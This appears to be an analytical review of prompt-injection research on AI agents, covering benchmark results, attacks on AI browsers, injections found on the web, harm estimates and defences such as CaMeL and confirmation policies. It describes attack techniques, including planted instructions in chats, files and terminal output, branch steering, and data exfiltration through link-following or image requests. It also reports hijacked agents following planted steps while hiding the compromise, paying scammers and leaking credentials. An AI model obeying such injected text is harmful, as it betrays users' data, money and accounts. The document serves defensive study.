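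| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| File on the server (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gist (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All channels (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| All except group chat (154) | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

Attacks sent through group chat always succeeded, at least partly because of how OpenClaw labels messages. It gives any group member's message the same label as the user's, while it labels emails, files and web pages as tool results. Training a model to rank the user above tool results can't help when the software presents a stranger as the user. The attack worked even from an account whose messages OpenClaw would have rejected outside the group, and switching to a more resistant model made no difference.

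The overall rates therefore depend heavily on the mix of cases. Opus 4.6's 10.7% represents 18 successful attacks, 15 of them in group chats. If the test had included twice as many chat cases, with attacks succeeding at the same rate, the model's overall rate would have been about 18%.

The repository attacks are also weak evidence of whether a model obeys planted instructions, because the harm is in code that the agent downloads and runs as part of a setup job. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that four cases are too few to estimate a rate.

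Attacks through files succeeded more often than attacks through email against four of the five models. GLM-5 did what the attacker wanted in half of the file cases but only 6% of the email cases. A file on the user's own machine may deserve somewhat more trust than a message from outside, but agents also download files, and an attacker can write those.

The researchers then added a filter for suspicious text and a set of rules that could block a tool call or send it to a person for approval. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. On ordinary tasks, the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls. But the researchers reran the same attacks, and seven of the rules were written for the resources those attacks targeted. The researchers do not claim general protection. An attacker who knew the rules might still find a harmful action that they allow, though this is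 harder than rewording a message to get past a filter.

### Attacks inside long terminal tasks

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work through a command line. Its 40 tasks include debugging, organising files and deploying software, and its 56 attacks have goals such as leaking keys, creating an administrator account or installing unverified packages. The attacker's text appears where an agent would naturally look during the task, such as in file names, configuration files and terminal output. The agent program, Mini-SWE-Agent, lets the model run one shell command per turn. The researchers collected 26,220 attacked runs without defences across 19 models.

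A judging model, GPT-4o mini, found on average that 19.6% of runs were compromised. Scripts that looked for concrete evidence, such as a changed credential, put the average at 15.4%. Both averages give every model equal weight, and the 19 include small open-weight models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so neither estimates the rate for a frontier model. The individual results are more useful:

| Model | Compromised, by judge | Compromised, by script | Ordinary tasks completed, by judge |
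|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.6% | 15.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% |

Newer models weren't always safer. Attacks compromised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more than twice as often as its predecessor in the table, and GPT-5 more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo. This may be partly because the older models were less able to complete any task, including the attacker's. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a step the job required, carried it out and then went back to the user's work. It completed that work in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have seen nothing wrong.

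Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate by the judge's count, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking the figure as a sign that the model resists attacks. The scripts found evidence of compromise in 11.4% of its runs.

GPT-5.4's measured attack success rate is also higher when scripts check the runs than when the judge, GPT-4o mini, does. When people reviewed a sample of runs, they found that GPT-4o mini tended to miss compromises. Its agreement with them was only moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a panel of three judging models reached 0.92. The scripts can also make mistakes, for example when a command that the task needs matches an attack's signature. For GPT-5.4, the safest reading is that attacks succeeded between an eighth and a fifth of the time.

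The software around the model also affected whether attacks succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Of these, 102 (22.4%) succeeded again, with rates ranging from 9.3% for GPT-5 Nano to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

The 22.4% covers only attacks that had already worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, so it isn't an attack success rate for those products. This selection makes the figure too high for attacks in general, though it also excludes any attack that might fail in Mini-SWE-Agent but succeed in Claude Code. Some of the drop would also have occurred in Mini-SWE-Agent itself, because an attack that works once may fail on the next run. Still, a company can't assume that a model's rate in one agent program holds in another.

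Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on a harder subset, where attacks on five models succeeded 58.2% of the time. Explicit instructions to ignore injected commands lowered this rate to 14.3%, although similar warnings had not helped GPT-4o against the false captions in the Carnegie Mellon tests. Paraphrasing outside text was less reliable and slightly raised the rate for two of the five models. Two separate safety classifiers, built to screen chat, lowered the rate only to about 44%. Some models completed fewer tasks when told to ignore injected commands, and Gemma 3 12B's completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points.

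### Office tasks and the newest models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, covers newer models than either university test. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises the benchmark's high success rates on frontier models, so it has an interest in finding attacks that work.

The company starts from the office tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and adds attacks modeled on ones its researchers have found in real products. In one kind of task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker may want to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort.

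| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The leaderboard labels these rates "k=5", which most likely means five attempts at each case. Every rate matches a whole number out of 210, such as 5 for Carbon, 21 for Fable 5.2 and 192 for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor may have run 210 cases and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked, or it may have run 42 cases five times each and counted all 210 attempts separately. The company describes its average of 34.9% as a share of test cases, which slightly favors the first design.

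The difference matters when comparing these figures with others. Under the first design, attackers broke 21 of 210 cases on Fable 5.2, with one to five successes in each, so the rate per attempt would be between 2% and 10% (21 to 105 out of 1,050). Under the second design, it would be exactly 10%.

Astra and Fable 5.2 differ by only five successful attacks, too few to show which is harder to attack. The gap between Carbon and Fable 5.2 is more convincing, and chance can't explain the improvement from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7. But Fable 5.2 did no better than the older Opus 5, and attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 31.4% for Kimi K3.

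These outside figures are especially useful for Gemini 4 because no attack success rate from Google itself is known. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in 2026 and found no published injection test for Gemini 3 either.

### Attacks on AI browsers

An AI browser, also called an agentic browser, contains an agent that can read the user's pages and sometimes act on them. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents one site's pages from reading or changing another's, so a user can keep a bank account open in one tab and a hostile site in the next. An agent that can see both tabs may carry information between them.

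Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), of the University of Washington, tested seven agentic browser products in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. On ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, they got one site's page to obtain content from another site, both when the attacker controlled the outer page and when the attacker controlled a frame embedded in it. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents enough access for such an attack. Simple injections didn't work on those three, but the researchers weren't trying to develop sophisticated ones.

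The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox had less access to embedded content and didn't type into pages even when the user asked. This limits both what an attacker can gain and what the user can do with the agent. Claude for Chrome and Agent Mode in Atlas could even read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported their findings to all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent substantive replies. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection, even though Atlas was the only product on which the researchers had completed their attack. Anthropic and Perplexity had not replied by the time of publication.

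OpenAI's objection has some merit. In the researchers' basic test of whether an agent would follow a page's instructions, the user explicitly asked it to. An agent that complies in that case may still resist the same text when the user has asked for something else. But a weak injection test doesn't undermine the paper's main point, which is about what happens after an injection succeeds.

Other researchers found the same weakness. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for the policy and found that existing products often broke it, even when no one was attacking them. In January, the security company Trail of Bits described working attacks that extracted users' data (*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, 2026). It didn't name the products, because their vendors had declined coordinated disclosure,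 in which researchers and vendors agree when to publish a flaw.

In June 2026, the security company LayerX reported a successful attack on six AI browsers and extensions: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's extension for Chrome. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) says that all six copied login credentials from a user's account and sent them to the attacker, and that none flagged this as a violation of its rules. The credentials were a harmless test file.

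LayerX reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Android Authority. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed it in Atlas, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without a fix, and the other three companies didn't respond. Mascellino was still seeking comment from the vendors when his article appeared.

Perplexity's Comet appears in both the LayerX and University of Washington studies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, gave Comet its highest autonomy rating and found no documented third-party safety testing of it. Perplexity has published research on defending against injections, but the index found no safety results for Comet itself.

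Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four more demonstrations in about ten days of July. In one, Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. This happened silently if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. The flaw is serious, but the attacker needs a hostile extension on the user's computer, so the demonstration doesn't measure how well Claude resists adversarial content on a web page.

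At the Black Hat conference in August, the security company Zenity Labs presented an attack that came from web pages. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that the attack hijacked agents in Atlas, Comet, Edge and Chrome, including Gemini and Claude, and that some vendors declined to patch the flaw.

### Why a demonstration gives no rate

A demonstration proves that an attack can work on a product in a certain state. It doesn't reveal how often, because researchers keep changing an attack until it succeeds and then publish the version that did. Suppose each try has a 0.5% chance of success, the per-attempt rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena competition. If the tries are independent, a researcher who makes 200 of them has a

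1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of at least one success. The resulting video would look the same as one of an attack that works every time.

LayerX's six-out-of-six result is therefore not a 100% attack success rate. But it does show that one idea worked across products from several companies, which is more worrying than six unrelated flaws. Measuring a rate would require fixing the attack in advance, running it many times on each product with ordinary user requests, and counting the failures too.

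Demonstrations can still reveal weaknesses that success rates miss, because a test of 129 prepared scenarios can't find a weakness that none of them covers. A single working attack is enough to justify a patch, even if it usually fails, because an attacker can easily repeat it.

### Attacks found on the open web

Planted instructions on the public web are rare and mostly crude. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 web archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. After removing false matches, such as articles about prompt injection, they were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000.

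The sites' own operators wrote 80.6% of these injections. Many wanted to protect their content, detect bots or waste an AI crawler's time. Others tried to improve what AI systems would say about a person or product. When injections from two other sources are included, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

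In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing such text. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models when the page arrived as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which showed where the text had come from, the rates were between 0.2% and 1.1%. The models had no tools in these trials, so the results don't measure whether an agent would have taken a harmful action.

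Google's own search of the web archive had similar results. Its threat intelligence staff found pranks, attempts to influence search results and instructions to keep AI systems away, along with a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious injections looked like experiments, and the staff saw no large-scale use of the stronger techniques that researchers had published. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

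Both searches looked for well-known phrases, so they were best at finding unsophisticated attacks. They could miss the most successful strategy in the Arena, imitating the model's own reasoning, because it doesn't require any of those phrases. The web archive also leaves out private email and most social media. One page in 124,000 is therefore a minimum for the public web, and it doesn't measure the risk from email.

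Attackers can also bring agents to their pages by manipulating search results. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns that did this. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and included instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one.

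The security company Zscaler built a test agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and tried it with 26 models. Four models paid for the fake licence: two open-weight Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also done worst in the Arena. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged the DeBank copy legitimate in one set-up. No model made that mistake when it also received the real site.

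Four out of 26 is a share of models, so it can't be compared with a share of attempts. Zscaler calls the results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", but the payments took place in a sandbox. SC Media reports that the scammer's real cryptocurrency wallet had received money, though not in the small amount the site requested. The site also targeted human programmers, and nothing published so far shows that a real user's agent paid.

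Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, because a payment of $1 to $5 would fall within most agents' spending limits and attract little attention. If he is right, researchers would also have trouble finding successful thefts.

### Why these rates differ from the developers'

Results from independent testers and developers differ less than the headline figures suggest. PromptArmor measured an attack success rate of 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, close to the 8.5% that OpenAI published for 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. For GPT-5.6 Sol, PromptArmor measured 33.3% and OpenAI reported 27.0%. The much lower 0.21% for Astra comes from OpenAI's test with GPT-Red, the kind of attacker that OpenAI had trained its models to resist.

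Safeguards probably explain more of the gap with Claude. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 10.0% of the time in PromptArmor's test, 4.8% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, and in none of the 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own test. Only Anthropic's result includes the safeguards of auto mode, while PromptArmor's test compares models rather than finished products.

No known independent test has attacked auto mode many times and reported a success rate, so the rate of zero is still Anthropic's own result. LayerX's report that Anthropic's patch failed gives some reason for caution about the company's browser safeguards, but it covers only one attack, and it isn't clear from the published accounts whether that attack would get past auto mode.

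The tasks and the attacker's goals differ as well. An agent setting up software has many legitimate reasons to run commands and install packages, so a harmful step can pass for part of the job, as evidently happened with GPT-5. Anthropic's browser scenarios use different tasks and attacks. Even one such choice can matter a great deal, since in Zhao and colleagues' tests the same model, Opus 4.6, resisted nearly every attack planted in an email or file but none sent as a group message.

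Some of the evidence is also too old to refute developers' figures for newer models. LayerX contacted vendors months before Anthropic released Opus 5 and OpenAI released Astra, and the University of Washington tests ended in February. But a flaw in how a browser separates sites could outlast several models.

The rates outsiders measured may be too high for current products because of age and missing safeguards, but some may be too low because of the attack methods used. Zhao and colleagues wrote their attacks in advance and ran the same ones on every model. The rate of 1 in 150 for Opus 4.6 could rise if an attacker practised on that model, as the rate for GPT-5 Mini did in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

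## What the reported rates mean for letting agents act alone on the web

Suppose ten million people each have an agent that reads 1,000 web pages a month. If one page in 10,000 carries an attack suited to the agent, and 1% of those attacks succeed, attackers would hijack agents about 10,000 times a month. Each user's agent would be hijacked once every 83 years on average. A 1% success rate can therefore seem negligible to a user but serious to the company that runs the agents. These inputs are all hypothetical, and the tests described so far can estimate only the success rate.

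### From a success rate to a number of hijacked agents

The expected number of hijacks per user each month is

N × h × s

N is the number of pages the agent reads, h is the share of those pages that carry a suitable attack, and s is the share of those attacks that succeed once the agent reads them. An attack is suitable if its goal is something the agent can do. In the example, 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1% gives 0.001 hijacks per user per month.

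A company can count N from its own records and estimate s by attacking its own product. The least known factor is h. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000. At that rate, the example's total would fall from 10,000 hijacks a month to about 800. But most of those instructions came from the sites' own operators, and nearly half were in HTTP headers, technical data that a browser doesn't show on the page. The attacker in the WASP tests instead planted injections in comments and similar user contributions, which Khodayari and colleagues found on only 127 of 1.2 billion pages. That is about one page in nine million, which would lower the total to about 11 a month.

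The true share of hostile pages could also be much higher, because the count is only a lower bound. Agents could encounter hostile pages more often than their share of a web archive, because the archive counts each page once, whereas an attacker would choose pages that many agents visit. Hostile pages will probably become more common if agents start to handle more money, because attackers will have more to gain.

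The average success rate from a test can also understate s, because attackers can practise on their own copy of an agent and publish only the text that usually works. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 email attack on ChatGPT that worked 50% of the time when tested with one particular user request. If every hostile page in the example were that effective, there would be 500,000 hijacks a month.

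The hijacks could also occur unevenly, which the monthly average doesn't show. An attacker doesn't need to pick victims, because a single public page can reach every agent that visits it. If agents visit a page a million times in a month and its attack succeeds 1% of the time, that page causes 10,000 hijacks. Many products run on the same few models, so text that works on one user's agent is likely to work on others. A company might see almost no hijacks for months and then a great many in a day. However, a sudden increase is easier to notice than scattered cases, and the company can block the page for everyone.

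Expected harm also depends on the average damage per hijack, L:

expected harm = N × h × s × L

A hijacked agent that can only read might give its user a wrong answer, while one with access to a bank account might empty the account. Companies and users can decide what an agent is able to do, even though they can't control how many hostile pages exist.

### What rate is low enough

Some security specialists hold that no measured rate is low enough if attackers can keep trying. The best known is Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) calls stopping 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" for web security. He later said the same of 99%, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. Anthropic's browser results support him, because the successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 were concentrated in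 a few scenarios. An attacker who finds one of those scenarios has a much higher chance of success than the average rate suggests.

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which reflects the opposite view, that low enough rates justify wide use. The company argues that people who approve each action by hand do worse than auto mode. Willison quotes its evidence, a study of 1,053 paid developers using a coding agent. The testers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

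Anthropic also commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which used 72 injection scenarios that it kept from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is the closest thing to an independent check on auto mode, but it covers coding agents, not browser agents. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample, attackers might still be able to break as many as about 4% of such scenarios.

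Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but wants more independent confirmation. In his example, an agent follows the documentation of a malicious software package and runs a helper program before testing the code, and the helper steals the user's data. Agents often run such commands for good reasons, so he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this attack.

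The study of human reviewers is a good argument for replacing approval requests with auto mode. It doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, since a company could also reduce that risk by giving the agent fewer permissions.

OpenAI took a position between these two in December 2025. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), it wrote that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that absolute guarantees are challenging. The company still expected to keep reducing the risk by finding attacks before criminals did. In one attack its own program had found, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

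The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* casts doubt on whether autonomous agents are viable. It also rejects the comparison between prompt injection and scams, arguing that this shifts responsibility onto users. People can learn to recognise a scam, but only the developer can repair a technical flaw in a model. Also, a scam that fools one person may not fool the next, whereas every copy of an agent runs on the same model.

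OpenAI has since changed its emphasis, but it is not known to have withdrawn its December statement. In March 2026 it wrote that the most effective attacks now resemble the manipulation of people, and that filters usually miss them because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie. It therefore recommends designing systems so that a successful attack can do little damage, much as an employer caps the refunds a customer service worker can give. OpenAI also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, though using one may not always be affordable.

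Google holds a similar view. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The developers and their critics therefore agree that a model will sometimes fail, but disagree about how much an agent should be able to do when that happens.

### Separating what an agent reads from what it does

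One way to limit the damage is to prevent outside text from determining the agent's actions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. They propose more limited agents, designed so that untrusted content they have read cannot trigger any harmful action.

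In the simplest of their six designs, the model turns the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, a separate copy of the model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. If a user asks for all of this month's invoices, a hostile file can get itself counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent send other files to a stranger.

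CaMeL, a system from Debenedetti et al. (2025), allows more complex tasks. Suppose again that a user wants a wireless mouse for under $20. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that searches the shop, gets the price of each mouse and puts the cheapest one in the cart. A second model reads the listings and returns the prices, but it has no tools. Other software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block actions that break set rules, such as emailing private data to a stranger.

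The seller's message that agents must buy the $45 mouse reaches only the second model, which can't buy anything. But the seller could still get that model to report a price of $15. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a formal analysis from 2026, likewise concludes that an injection can't add an action to the plan but can make an answer wrong. In the terms of the Carnegie Mellon tests, this design prevents goal misdirection but not illusioning.

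*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the CaMeL defence works when several agents cooperate. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. In every attack that succeeded despite CaMeL, one agent had copied outside text into its instructions to another, which then trusted that text. When the researchers made the agents pass such text through a separate channel, no attack succeeded.

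CaMeL's average reduction in attack success comes mostly from older models. It lowered the rate from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without it. The attacks were fixed, so GPT-5.5 might do worse against an attacker who adapts. CaMeL's protection is less sensitive to new wording because it doesn't rely on a model recognising the attack.

This protection makes agents less useful. On a different set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average.

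Planning in advance takes more work for agents that operate a screen, because they normally look at it before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write the whole plan beforehand, with a branch for each thing the screen might show. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo's tasks.

The researchers report that this design kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the restriction. They counted a task as completed if any of five plans worked. With only one plan per task, the figure was 28%. A user who wants a job done once should expect a rate closer to 28%, at least with models of that generation.

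Foerster and colleagues also found an attack on the restricted agent that they call branch steering. The attacker was limited to actions already in the plan, but a plan for browsing the web has to include clicking. The plan also included closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that imitated one could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Having a second model check each click didn't reliably prevent this.

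### Withholding access

Another approach assumes that attackers will sometimes control the agent and limits what they can gain. Willison warns against combining three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's data and send it to the attacker. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails even if the model obeys the attacker.

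The ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove, but an agent can send information in unexpected ways. Claude's chat product, for example, could open only web addresses that came from the user, a search, or a link on a page it had already opened, so that an attacker couldn't make it put private data into a new address. Willison describes how Ayush Paul got around this in July 2026 by building a site with a link for each letter and getting Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following such links.

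ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began offering more widely in June 2026. It restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Injections can still reach the model and cause it to give wrong answers. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at higher risk and acknowledges that it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison welcomes it because it doesn't depend on an AI system's judgement, but infers that ChatGPT's normal settings don't provide robust protection against determined data thieves.

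In the normal settings, a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. If so, it blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for approval.

Users can also limit an agent's access themselves. OpenAI advises them to keep the Atlas agent logged out of websites unless a task requires an account, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to review all their email and do whatever is needed. No known test measures how much either step helps. Logging out probably doesn't make the model harder to hijack, but it prevents a hijacked agent from using the user's accounts on those sites.

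These restrictions have to match the harm a company or user wants to prevent. An agent that can't send data out may still delete files or buy the wrong product.

### What a confirmation policy changes

Many agents ask the user before they take an important step. OpenAI tested how a policy of asking first affected GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in realistic workplace applications, including email, web browsers and sales software. The policy is a set of written instructions for when the model should stop and ask, for example before a purchase, and users get it by default. The table shows how often OpenAI recorded each kind of unintended outcome.

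| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI made these tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, so an agent could send a document to the wrong person with no attacker involved. The results aren't attack success rates, but they matter here because a user who lets an agent act alone risks such mistakes as well as attacks.

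The policy helped Sol much more than Astra. It reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths, probably because a purchase is an easy place to stop and ask. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so changing the model had a larger effect than adding the policy. Astra's data exfiltration rate didn't improve, but the difference of 0.2 percentage points may be due to chance. The published table doesn't include the number of runs.

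A confirmation policy also has two weaknesses against attackers. First, a hijacked model may not follow it. Software outside the model that refuses to place an order without the user's approval would avoid this problem. Second, the user may not notice that something is wrong. In the study that Anthropic cites, 86% of the developers approved the dangerous command.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users will approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful user can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters. Checking an email is also harder through a voice assistant than on a computer. Confirmation should work best when requests are rare and easy to judge at a glance, as with a product's name and price.

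### Reading, buying and handling email

The published rates apply to some uses of agents better than others. The table lists the most relevant ones for three common uses.

| Use | Relevant results |
|---|---|
| Reading public pages while logged out | Models followed planted text in 0.2% to 1.1% of summaries when the page kept its structure, and smaller models in up to 8% when it didn't (Khodayari and colleagues). In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts without safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with auto mode. |
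| Buying within a spending limit | Four of 26 models paid for a fake licence in Zscaler's test. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases with the confirmation policy, without necessarily facing an attacker (OpenAI). |
| Handling a logged-in mailbox | One of 50 email attacks succeeded on Claude Opus 4.6 and ten of 50 on GPT-5.3-Codex in the LivePI tests. PromptArmor measured rates of 7.6% for Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 in office tasks. |

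An agent that only reads public pages, with no accounts or way to buy anything, can do little direct damage. The main danger is that it will give the user false information. The rates in the table mostly measure whether a model follows instructions, so they are a poor guide to how often it will believe a false claim. The Carnegie Mellon tests measured something close to belief in false claims, but on models from 2023 and 2024. Comparing sources should help, since no model in Zscaler's test trusted the fake DeBank site when it also received the real one.

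An agent that is logged out of websites can still have private data. Paul's attack on Claude worked because the assistant remembered details from the user's earlier conversations. An agent that reads strangers' pages is safer without that memory.

A spending limit caps the money an attacker can take. If the limit is $50 and attackers take all of it in each of the 10,000 monthly hijacks from the first example, the loss is $500,000 a month, or five cents per user, which a company could refund. But the limit has to apply to total spending and not only to each purchase, because an attacker can charge small amounts many times. The payment system also has to enforce the limit, so that a hijacked model can't change it.

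In OpenAI's attack on an office vending machine, the attacker got the price down to $0.50, the lowest the system allowed. That hard limit didn't stop the attacker from also cancelling another customer's order. Similarly, a spending limit wouldn't stop a shopping agent from giving away the user's personal data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a hotel description containing instructions for a booking agent to put that data in the comments field, where the hotel could receive it without the user losing any money.

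A mailbox is the most dangerous of the three because it combines private data, messages from strangers and the ability to send mail. It can also give an attacker access to other accounts, since many services send password resets by email, and this damage can't be capped the way a spending limit caps purchases.

Attackers can also email users directly, so the number of these attacks doesn't depend on the share of hostile pages on the web. If every user receives one suitable attack a month and 1% succeed, the expected number of hijacks is 0.01 per user per month, ten times as many as in the web example, or 100,000 a month among ten million users. Spam filters would stop some of these messages, but an attacker can make one look like ordinary business mail, as in the attack that worked on ChatGPT half the time.

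Planning actions in advance suits email better than general browsing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant rarely needs outside text to decide which actions to take, so fixing the plan before it reads any should make it only slightly less useful. A hostile message could still affect what the assistant writes or whom it writes to. For example, if a user asks the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants, the sender can ask for something confidential.

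A company can reduce this danger by letting the assistant write drafts but not send them, though it still has to check for less obvious ways that data could leak. For example, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reports that those messages could contain images from outside websites, and that when the user opened a message, the request for the image could carry private data to an attacker.
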